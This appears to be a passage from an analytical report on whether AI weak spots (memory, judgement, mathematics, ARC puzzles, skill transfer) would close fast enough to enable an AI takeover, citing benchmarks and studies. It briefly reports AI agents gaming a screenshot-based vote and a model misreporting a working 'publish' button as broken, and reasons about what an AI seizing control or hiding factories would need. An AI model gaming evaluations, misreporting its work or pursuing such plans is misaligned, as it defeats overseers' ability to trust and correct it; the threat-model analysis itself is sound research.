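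The best reason to think this weakness is temporary is that good notes can replace a lot of memory. When a long session with a coding agent filled the model's input, the usual solution was to summarise everything so far. Each summary could leave out something important, such as why an earlier fix had failed. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model can keep notes throughout a session in OpenAI's coding tool and search the earlier material if the notes are missing something.

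Notes work well for facts, plans and the names of contacts. They probably work less well for skills, since reading about negotiation doesn't make someone a good negotiator. An AI also has to reread its notes each time, so a long enough set would take up much of its input.

### Taste, judgement and noticing mistakes

Mollick tested Fable 5.2 before its release and described the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and he thinks this model "almost" qualifies. He finds that its weaknesses now have more to do with taste and judgement than with simple errors or made-up facts.

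One of Mollick's tests was to make an enjoyable online version of a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first attempt was accurate but dull, a fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, it produced a childish game that involved ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems with great confidence, without taking into account what Auden had written about them. Fable could fix each problem in minutes but didn't identify any of them on its own. Mollick isn't sure how much of this was due to the AI and how much was due to his not saying what he wanted.

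Mollick also asked for original research, and Fable wrote a paper on how the cost of registering a company affects the number of new companies. He thought it was better than he'd expect from a second-year PhD student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

The clearest failure came in a longer project. Fable led teams of AI agents that built 328 small 3D worlds in two days, according to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). Some of the worlds were poor, and three teams had independently made a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told the agents to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones.

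When the agents polished a world, the new version had to beat the old one in a blind vote on 12 screenshots, so the teams began to fix only what appeared in the screenshots. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules. Each new problem led to another rule, and after 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words. The number of new worlds fell from hundreds a day to about a dozen.

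Nearly every project had agents whose job was to find mistakes. They found plenty and added fixes, but none of them asked whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun. An AI carrying out a secret plan for months would need to ask questions like these itself, because it wouldn't have a person like Mollick to step in.

This weakness may be easier to fix than it looks. Mollick got Fable to set up a separate team of agents to review the process. Output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day, and most of the quality checks stayed in place. So Fable could fix the problem once someone told it to look, and developers could easily schedule such reviews. Mollick also admits that his instruction was vague and notes that people build pointless bureaucracies too.

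An AI that could always tell when it needed a review would be harder to build. Toner describes an earlier case in which a Gemini model selling T-shirts online reported that the shop's "publish" button was broken. The button worked, but Gemini wasn't clicking it properly. Models still overlook some of their mistakes, though these are now much subtler.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes Mollick as wondering "a bit anxiously" how long this phase will last. It's hard to tell, because nobody has a good way to score taste or knowing when to stop. Questions about clocks and furniture have right answers, so developers can measure a model's mistakes and train it to make fewer. A model's judgement might improve just as quickly without any score showing it.

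## How weak spots in mathematics and abstract puzzles closed

Mathematics and abstract puzzles used to be standard examples of what language models couldn't do. Researchers had scored models on both for years, so we can see roughly when each weakness disappeared and what developers had changed beforehand.

### Competition mathematics

The AIME is a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, with whole-number answers that a computer can mark. On the 2024 exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 questions, or 12%. In September 2024, four months after releasing GPT-4o, the company introduced o1, which solved an average of 11.1, or 74%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

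OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to work through problems step by step, and it let the model reason for much longer before answering. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more reasoning time. o1 solved 83% of the questions when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. The second method used more computing power during the exam and scored 19 percentage points higher than a single attempt.

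Some of the silly mistakes went away too. Karpathy had posted his example about 9.11 and 9.9 only seven weeks before o1 came out. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that o1 got that comparison right, and that it also correctly answered that 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters and that 20 pairs of dice can't add up to 250. Language models had always been bad at multi-step mathematics, and much of that weakness disappeared between two releases from one company.

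The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder because contestants have to write proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that the company tested in July 2024 on that year's six contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry, and AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics written in a formal language. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, which was silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language.

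A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a gold-medal result. The score was only slightly better, but the company used a version of its general-purpose Gemini model, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The earlier result had come from a targeted effort using specialized tools, which the general model did not need.

### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The hardest group, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and some would take a specialist days to solve. An AI model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer then checks the answer.

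| When | Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Original | 6.3% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

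The first score comes from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025), which also reports that most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI reported the next four, and the last two come from OpenAI's launch table for Astra.

Better models explain much, but not all, of the rise. In November 2025, Epoch raised the amount of text a model could read and write per problem tenfold because models kept running out (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). The test also had many mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Digital Applied (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old set and 72.5% on the new one, so roughly 37 points of apparent progress came from fixing the test.

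This means the weakness was never as bad as it looked, since some of the models that scored 10% or 20% in 2025 had probably lost marks for correct answers. It also means nobody can say exactly how fast the gap closed, because the early models and Astra were scored on different sets of problems.

Contamination is another worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. If its models had learned the answers, they should have done better on those 28 than on the other 20. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it's the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% and 50%.

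How a company runs its own tests can matter more. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model on an earlier version of FrontierMath, while Epoch got 11% with its own software.

Tier 4 tests whether a model can find an answer that the problem's author already knows. Research also requires proofs, often of things nobody has proved before. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved in their own work but never published, and expert referees marked the AI systems' proofs. In June 2026, before Astra, the best system got 6 out of 10. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this was short of top human experts.

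Open problems are harder still. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to give its proof in Lean. Astra settled two and the other four models settled none. Over many further attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra settled five.

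One of the five problems dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two groups have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős guessed that the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved him wrong.

No person had solved any of these 68 problems, so a score of 2 doesn't show a gap relative to people. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the test doesn't measure the ability to find good problems. They quote a mathematician who says that working out what to prove is often much harder than proving it. This is close to the gap in taste that Mollick found.

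### Abstract puzzles and the cost of closing a gap

The other history starts with ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the missing half of another pair. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain several blue outlines, and the second might be the same except that every outline without a gap is filled with yellow. The solver has to work out this rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but it was hard for language models because each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles doesn't help much.

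GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet co-founded ARC Prize to run the test, which it now calls ARC-AGI-1. Years earlier, programs that tried lots of possible rules had scored up to 50%, so language models were still far behind a fairly crude method despite a great deal of extra training. Even o1, which did so well on the AIME, got only modest scores, ARC Prize noted at the time.

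In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, on 100 private puzzles. The results depended on how much computing power it used:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Expensive | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Using 172 times as much computing power raised the score by another 12 points. The dollar figures for computing are rough because they depend on which price list you use. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of a different run, on 400 public puzzles, at $6,677, and ARC Prize's current figure for that run is ten times higher.

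Chollet thought that scaling up the older kind of model would never have worked, because such a model stores millions of small procedures and applies whichever fits, but can't combine them into a new one. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, with something like a second model judging which look promising, though he said this was speculation. A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much of the jump came from that training, because it hadn't tested a version without it.

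The score was above the human average of 64.2% that Morris and colleagues use. But even at its most expensive setting, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy.

### Newer puzzles, and the software around the model

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following month scored about 3%. A different system had scored 87.5% on the earlier set, so the harder puzzles explain only part of the drop. Still, the gap seemed to have reopened.

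The gap closed again within a year and a half. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 95.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 92.5%, and three of Anthropic's models between 89% and 91%. Chollet had expected a smart person to score over 95% without training. Two competing companies reached scores this high at about the same time, so a trick known to only one of them probably doesn't explain the results.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, was a bigger change. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, but the score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a typical person. That makes the scoring strict, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would get only 48% on the public games.

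The best model scored about 0.5% at launch. OpenAI found that much of its models' poor performance came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record of the game got too long, dropped the oldest moves. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

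In September, ARC Prize tested Astra both ways, on private games. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| How much Astra reasoned | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticized many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain between two models released in the same year.

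With the memory features, how long Astra reasoned hardly mattered. So the standard harness seems to have largely tested whether a model could write notes good enough to make up for its lack of memory. Astra's notes were unusually compact, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the other column is more informative about takeover, because an AI trying to seize control would use whatever memory software it could get. A developer who saw only the 7.8% score might have concluded that the model could not learn a new environment, when the low score was partly due to a setting.

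### How long each weakness lasted

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | Over four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 3% (o3, April 2025) | 95.0% (Astra, September 2026) | 17 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 97.6% (Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (Astra, September 2026) | 6 months |

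The designers of the later tests looked for things that AI was bad at, and their tests lasted less and less time. This is some evidence that new weak spots disappear faster than old ones did.

It wouldn't be fair to treat the first row like the others, though. In 2020, few people were trying to get language models to solve ARC puzzles, and reasoning models didn't exist. By the time the other tests came out, reasoning models existed, and AI companies were spending far more and quoting ARC scores in their launch announcements. There are also only four tests, and two of them are sequels to another.

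Chollet wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Humanity's First Exam showed that it was still possible to create such tasks in November 2026, though the best models missed few of its questions.

### Would other gaps close the same way?

Mathematics and abstract puzzles suit reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check most of the answers. So someone could accept everything above and still expect weaknesses in judgement or persuasion to last.

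The Olympiad is a partial answer to this objection, because Gemini's 2025 proofs were in ordinary language and people had to mark them. Improvement can therefore spread from answers a computer can check to arguments it can't, at least within mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is also a partial answer, since the model can't see its score while it plays. But a game with fixed rules and a definite way to win is still much more clearly defined than most situations in life. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that Astra's result doesn't make it AGI.

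The o1 model improved unevenly on GPT-4o. On a test of PhD-level science questions, its single-try accuracy was higher by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred answers from an early version of o1 to GPT-4o's for mathematics and coding, but not for some writing tasks. The gains in mathematics seem to have widened the gap between mathematics and writing.

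Models that score high on an old test can also score much lower on a new version. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company worried that models had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so exposure in training may not explain the whole drop. Astra's perfect score was misleading, but it still led Sol on the new version, scoring about seven times as high.

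### Weaknesses that people listed before 2024

Mathematics and ARC are famous examples partly because AI progressed on them so quickly, so choosing them makes gaps look easy to close. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's similar complaint that companies announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and they call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

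One way to estimate what share of weak spots closed is to use a list written before the results were known. In May 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, published an open letter to Elon Musk listing five things he thought AI still wouldn't be able to do in 2029.

| What Marcus thought AI wouldn't do | Evidence by late 2026 | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on | 53.6% on questions about everyday pictures and videos, against 93.1% for people | No |
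| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, characters and motives | Astra scored 96.3% at finding the right passage in texts longer than most novels | Probably |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Robots are improving, mostly at much simpler tasks | No |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | The best scores on several shorter coding tests are between 54% and 74% | No |
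| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Models have written Lean proofs of research results, but can still fail to formalise a correct argument | Mostly |

By this rough count, two of the five gaps have closed or nearly closed, though Marcus's deadline is still three years away. None of the tests in the table matches his wording exactly. Finding a passage in a novel, for instance, isn't the same as understanding why a character lied. Marcus also picked things he expected to stay hard, so his list is biased in the opposite direction from a list of AI's greatest successes.

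A second list comes from people who were much more enthusiastic. Researchers at Microsoft, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), argued that GPT-4 was an early form of AGI and named eight areas in which it needed to improve:

- **Mostly closed, at least in mathematics:** planning ahead and making conceptual leaps.
- **Partly closed:** long-term memory, with the help of notes.
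- **Still open:** knowing when it is guessing, learning continually, being transparent and consistent, and coping with small changes in how a question is put.
- **Hard to judge:** adapting to individual users, and avoiding the fallacies that people fall for.

Some of the remaining gaps have shrunk. On OpenAI's own test, the rate of made-up claims fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. But transparency may have got worse, since OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

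Across the two lists, three of the 13 weaknesses have closed or mostly closed, one has partly closed, seven are still open and two are hard to judge. The lists overlap and someone else might score a few entries differently, but it would be hard to conclude from them that most gaps close within a couple of years. Some of the open ones, such as learning from experience and knowing when you are wrong, would also matter in a takeover.

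An open gap may not last, however. In the summer of 2024, a list like this would have counted ARC puzzles as an open gap, because results had barely improved in four years. That December, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher than earlier systems.

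## Whether scale and reinforcement learning even out abilities

Developers knew their models were bad at mathematics and abstract puzzles, and could train them on thousands of similar problems. Such training is much harder to do for long-term planning or reading people, which a takeover probably requires. But those abilities might improve anyway as developers build bigger models and train them on other tasks. How much they improve depends on how well the skills learned on those tasks transfer.

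### Practice in a simulated house

ALFWorld is a text-only simulation of a house. An agent reads a description of a room, writes an action such as "open fridge" or "take apple", and reads what happened. If the action isn't valid, the reply is always "Nothing happens." At the end, a program gives the agent a 1 if it has done the task and a 0 if it hasn't.

ALFWorld is one of five training environments in a study by Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* Their models tried each task eight times. The training method then gives every attempt a value that depends on how the others went:

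*A* = (*R* − *R̄*) / *s*

where *R* is the attempt's score, *R̄* is the average score of the eight and *s* is their standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. These values set how strongly training encourages or discourages the actions in each attempt.

If all eight attempts fail, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing. Something like this seems to have happened in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026). Liu, Guan and colleagues report that their model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, even after extensive reinforcement learning. They had to train it to imitate expert demonstrations first.

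Reinforcement learning could easily make abilities more uneven, because it strengthens what a model can already do some of the time and needs a way to score the result. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that open-ended writing has no automatic check, and that models trained without one tend to produce fluent but poor text.

On the other hand, an agent looking for an apple also practises remembering where it has looked and trying something else when a plan fails. Those habits would help with many tasks that nobody can score. If they carry over well, training on tasks with automatic checks could also improve performance on tasks without them.

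### Greenblatt and Patel on skills that are hard to train

In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed about whether scale and reinforcement learning even out AI's abilities. They were discussing whether AI that automates AI research would soon be better than people at everything, including politics and business.

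Patel thinks much of AI's recent progress comes from human experts. Companies have paid them to write example solutions and build training environments for programming, law and many other fields. He doubts anyone could have made GPT-3.5 much better at programming without such data, and he expects the same problem with negotiating a trade deal or running Google. Those tasks take a long time and depend on the real world, so developers can't easily simulate and repeat them.

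Greenblatt replied that expert data matters less than it seems. He guessed that removing the last two doublings, leaving about a quarter of the data, wouldn't make a huge difference. He thought training environments improved mainly because developers learned which ones to build and used AI to help build them. He also guessed that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, but that the economy would stop without it.

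Both could be right, because they are talking about different quantities of data. Some expert data may be essential, as the demonstrations were in SciWorld, while another billion dollars' worth may add little. If so, progress in negotiation depends mainly on whether developers have enough data to get started.

Greenblatt's more important argument is that an AI might not need data about each field. Developers could train it in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out what is going on, learn quickly from feedback, and deal with the consequences of its mistakes. It might then be able to learn a job at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, even if its training included nothing about the company.

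His evidence is how well models learn unfamiliar software. He estimates that today's best models can understand a large code base in an hour about as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from 2024 and early 2025 could match only about a day of human learning. These are his impressions, and software is where models have had the most practice. A code base is also written down, unlike much of what Toner's colleague knows about her university's finances.

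Patel said that very smart people often aren't effective in fields they don't know, and that a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt asked how much time the graduate would have to learn, and argued that most fields are shallow enough for a quick generalist to pick up. But a negotiator who learns on the job may spoil the deal first, and an AI attempting a takeover would have the same problem.

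Greenblatt also claimed that it's hard to name a field where results are difficult to check and AI didn't improve a lot between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos. He gave essay writing as an example of a hard-to-check field where it did improve. This is some evidence of transfer, but companies were also training their models on human ratings of essays during those years, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from training on other tasks.

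He readily accepted that AI could improve a lot at something and still be much worse than a human professional. Although he is the more optimistic of the two about transfer, he expects AI to remain by far the best at some things and quite a bit worse at others. Fable 5.2's bad negotiating in the vending-machine simulation is compatible with both views.

Greenblatt thinks AI could transform the world even if political skills didn't transfer, as long as it was good enough at designing chips, factories and robots. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and Maxim guns, and said you wouldn't need to be good at persuading Parliament. If so, social skills would matter less for a takeover, but an AI would still need people to let it build the factories, or a way to hide them.

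### Training on one thing and testing on another

Patel called the amount of transfer an empirical question, and several research teams have tried to measure it in small models. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report one of the most encouraging results in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone. Its average score rose from 27.7% to 53.8% on four mathematics tests, from about 30% to 51% on four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine, and from 45.7% to 53.2% on four tests that need less reasoning, such as following instructions. (The paper prints 60% instead of 51%, but the individual scores don't average to 60%.)

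The training method mattered a great deal. The same model improved almost as much at mathematics when trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, but its average on the last group of tests fell to 21.1%.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much worse results. It compared 18 models that others had trained by reinforcement learning with the versions from before that training. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere.

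Hu and colleagues also trained copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on questions in those fields did help with mathematics and programming.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a more tightly controlled experiment. They gave copies of a small Qwen3 model the same amount of training and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. A program checked the answers in mathematics, while the reward for conversation came from a second model trained on human preferences between answers.

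| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with an automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two tests are competition mathematics. The other two measure how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's. Mathematics training improved conversation a lot, but much less than conversation training did. Conversation training improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did, except on the hardest problems.

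More training on questions with checkable answers didn't help. Another model of the same size trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, with a model checking its final answers. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained only on mathematics.

These results partly support both men. Training with automatic checks alone left conversational ability well behind, as Patel might expect. But the conversation training used general human preferences rather than experts in each field. The reward model learned these preferences once and could then apply them to any number of answers. The judge in these tests was also an AI model, though, so it may have favored the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

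### Agents in unfamiliar environments

The experiments above used questions that a model answers in a single response. Xi and colleagues tested agents, which are closer to what a takeover would require. Their five environments were the simulated house, an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game and a grid world. The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, when they trained a model in one environment and tested it in all five.

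| Model | Gain in the environment it trained in | Gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (3 billion parameters) | 51 | 3.3 |
| Larger (7 billion parameters) | 41 | 3.4 |

The averages hide large differences between training environments. Training with the search engine raised the larger model's score in the online shop from 28.6% to 47.1%. The model learned to search for a few key details, whereas the original model pasted the whole instruction into the search bar. But training in the grid world lowered the shop score to 10.3%. The grid world lists the allowed actions at every step, and the model seems to have become dependent on the list.

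Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that scores in other environments fell while scores in the training environment rose. They also found that a less realistic environment could be better practice. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared a model for the simulated laboratory better than ALFWorld did, though ALFWorld is a simulated house with tasks very similar to the laboratory's. Training transferred best from environments that required sifting through long descriptions and making long plans.

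Liu and colleagues then found that adding a little irrelevant text to the descriptions consistently improved transfer. Having the model reason step by step also helped preserve its abilities in other areas. So developers can increase transfer without knowing what the AI will be used for.

Differences in the starting models may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues started from models fresh out of pretraining, which often improve a lot with almost any further training. Hu and colleagues excluded such models, so theirs had fewer easy gains left. All of these models are tiny compared with Astra or Fable 5.2, and most were trained on one narrow kind of task, which AI companies have no reason to do.

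### More variety

Greenblatt's argument relies on a very wide range of training environments, and there is some evidence that variety helps. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained three small models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Models trained in more environments scored better on tool-use tasks they hadn't seen, although going from 75 to 85 helped less than going from 50 to 75.

Variety can also matter more than quantity. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. *SPADE* (2026) reviews several other experiments and concludes that more environments lead to better generalisation.

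But all of this is transfer to fairly similar tasks. Using a new software tool is much more like using the previous 85 than like persuading a sceptical politician. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) also argues for more variety, and notes that today's agents often collapse when the rules of their environment change. That would be a serious weakness in a takeover attempt, since people would change the rules as soon as they noticed it.

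### Do scores rise together?

Another way to look for transfer is to check whether models that are good at one thing are good at others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Because the scores are so closely related, Epoch AI can combine them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI currently uses 41 benchmarks for this. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, but the index is Epoch's own. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

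expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

where *C* is the model's index, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Much of the correlation may reflect when the models were released. Models from 2025 beat models from 2019 at almost everything, so any two tests that include models from both years will rank them similarly. This would happen even if developers had to improve every ability separately.

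Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

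The post finds that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Models that score high on a weaker second factor tend to be good at agent tasks and bad at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

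*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the main factor changed over time, using four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The share was highest when companies were mostly making models bigger, and lowest after reasoning models arrived. This fits the idea that scale improves all abilities together, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes them more uneven. But the figure for the reasoning-model period comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't statistically confirm a second factor.

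Abilities could be perfectly correlated and still be uneven. Suppose three successive models score 40, 60 and 80 at programming, and 5, 10 and 15 at vision. The correlation is 1, but the gap has grown from 35 to 65 points. The index has a related limitation, because Epoch AI aligns its separate scales for mathematics and software with the general one. The scales can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for an AI, but not that AI in general is much better at mathematics than at something else.

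The benchmarks also cover only abilities that someone has found a way to score. We can learn from them that programming and science improve together, but not whether negotiation or deception improves too.

### Improving without catching up

Weak abilities improve at least sometimes when models train on other things. Whether they catch up depends on how much they improve compared with abilities that get direct training. One way to measure this is to divide the gain from training on something else by the gain from training on the task itself, as the table does for the results of Yin and colleagues and for the larger model of Xi and colleagues.

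| Trained on | Tested on | Gain | Gain from direct training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | MATH500 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 93% |
| Conversation | AIME | 4.0 | 6.6 | 61% |
| Mathematics | Arena-Hard | 37.7 | 52.9 | 71% |
| Mathematics | AlpacaEval | 25.6 | 56.9 | 45% |
| One agent environment | Four other environments | 3.4 | 41.5 | 8% |

The last row is the most worrying for Greenblatt's argument because its agents have to cope with a new situation. It also has the narrowest training, in a single environment, so it probably understates what a company could achieve with thousands.

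The earlier table of imaginary systems shows why the share matters. System B scores 400 at hacking and 120 at planning, and a takeover needs 150 at planning. Suppose developers train it only on hacking, and its planning score rises by 8% as much as its hacking score. Hacking would have to rise by 375 points, to 775, before planning reached 150. If the share were 93%, hacking would have to rise by only about 32 points.

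Planning improves in both cases, but so does the other ability, and the gap between them widens. It grows from 280 points to 625 with the low share, but only slightly with the high one. So how far ahead the other abilities are when the weakest one becomes good enough depends heavily on transfer.

### What would settle the dispute

Patel is running an experiment with Jerry Han, a college student, to find out how much progress came from data and how much from better methods. They plan to train models on 2026 data using the best methods from each year since 2019, and to train models on each year's data using today's methods. But as Greenblatt pointed out, most improvements in pretraining data come from research into filtering web pages, not from experts writing more data. So the experiment could show that data matters enormously without showing that data written by experts does.

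Greenblatt suggested a more relevant comparison between two models. One would be trained with today's methods on internet data, with very little help from experts, and the other with 2024 methods and a great deal of expert data. If the first did better, expert data would look less important than Patel thinks. But this wouldn't show what happens to skills that neither model has practised.

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that they can't have trained on, and checking whether the scores rise with general capability. Outsiders don't know what companies have put in their training data, so a company would probably have to run the test itself. It could leave all negotiation out of one model's reinforcement learning, steadily add unrelated environments, and measure the profit the model makes when bargaining with experienced people for real money. A second copy would train on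 negotiation directly, to show how much improvement was possible.

If Greenblatt is right, the first model would keep improving as the variety of environments grew, and would get much of the benefit of direct training. If Patel is right, it would stay far behind until it trained on records of real negotiations. The bargaining would have to last weeks, against opponents who change their tactics, because a model that does well in a ten-minute haggle might still be unable to negotiate a trade deal.

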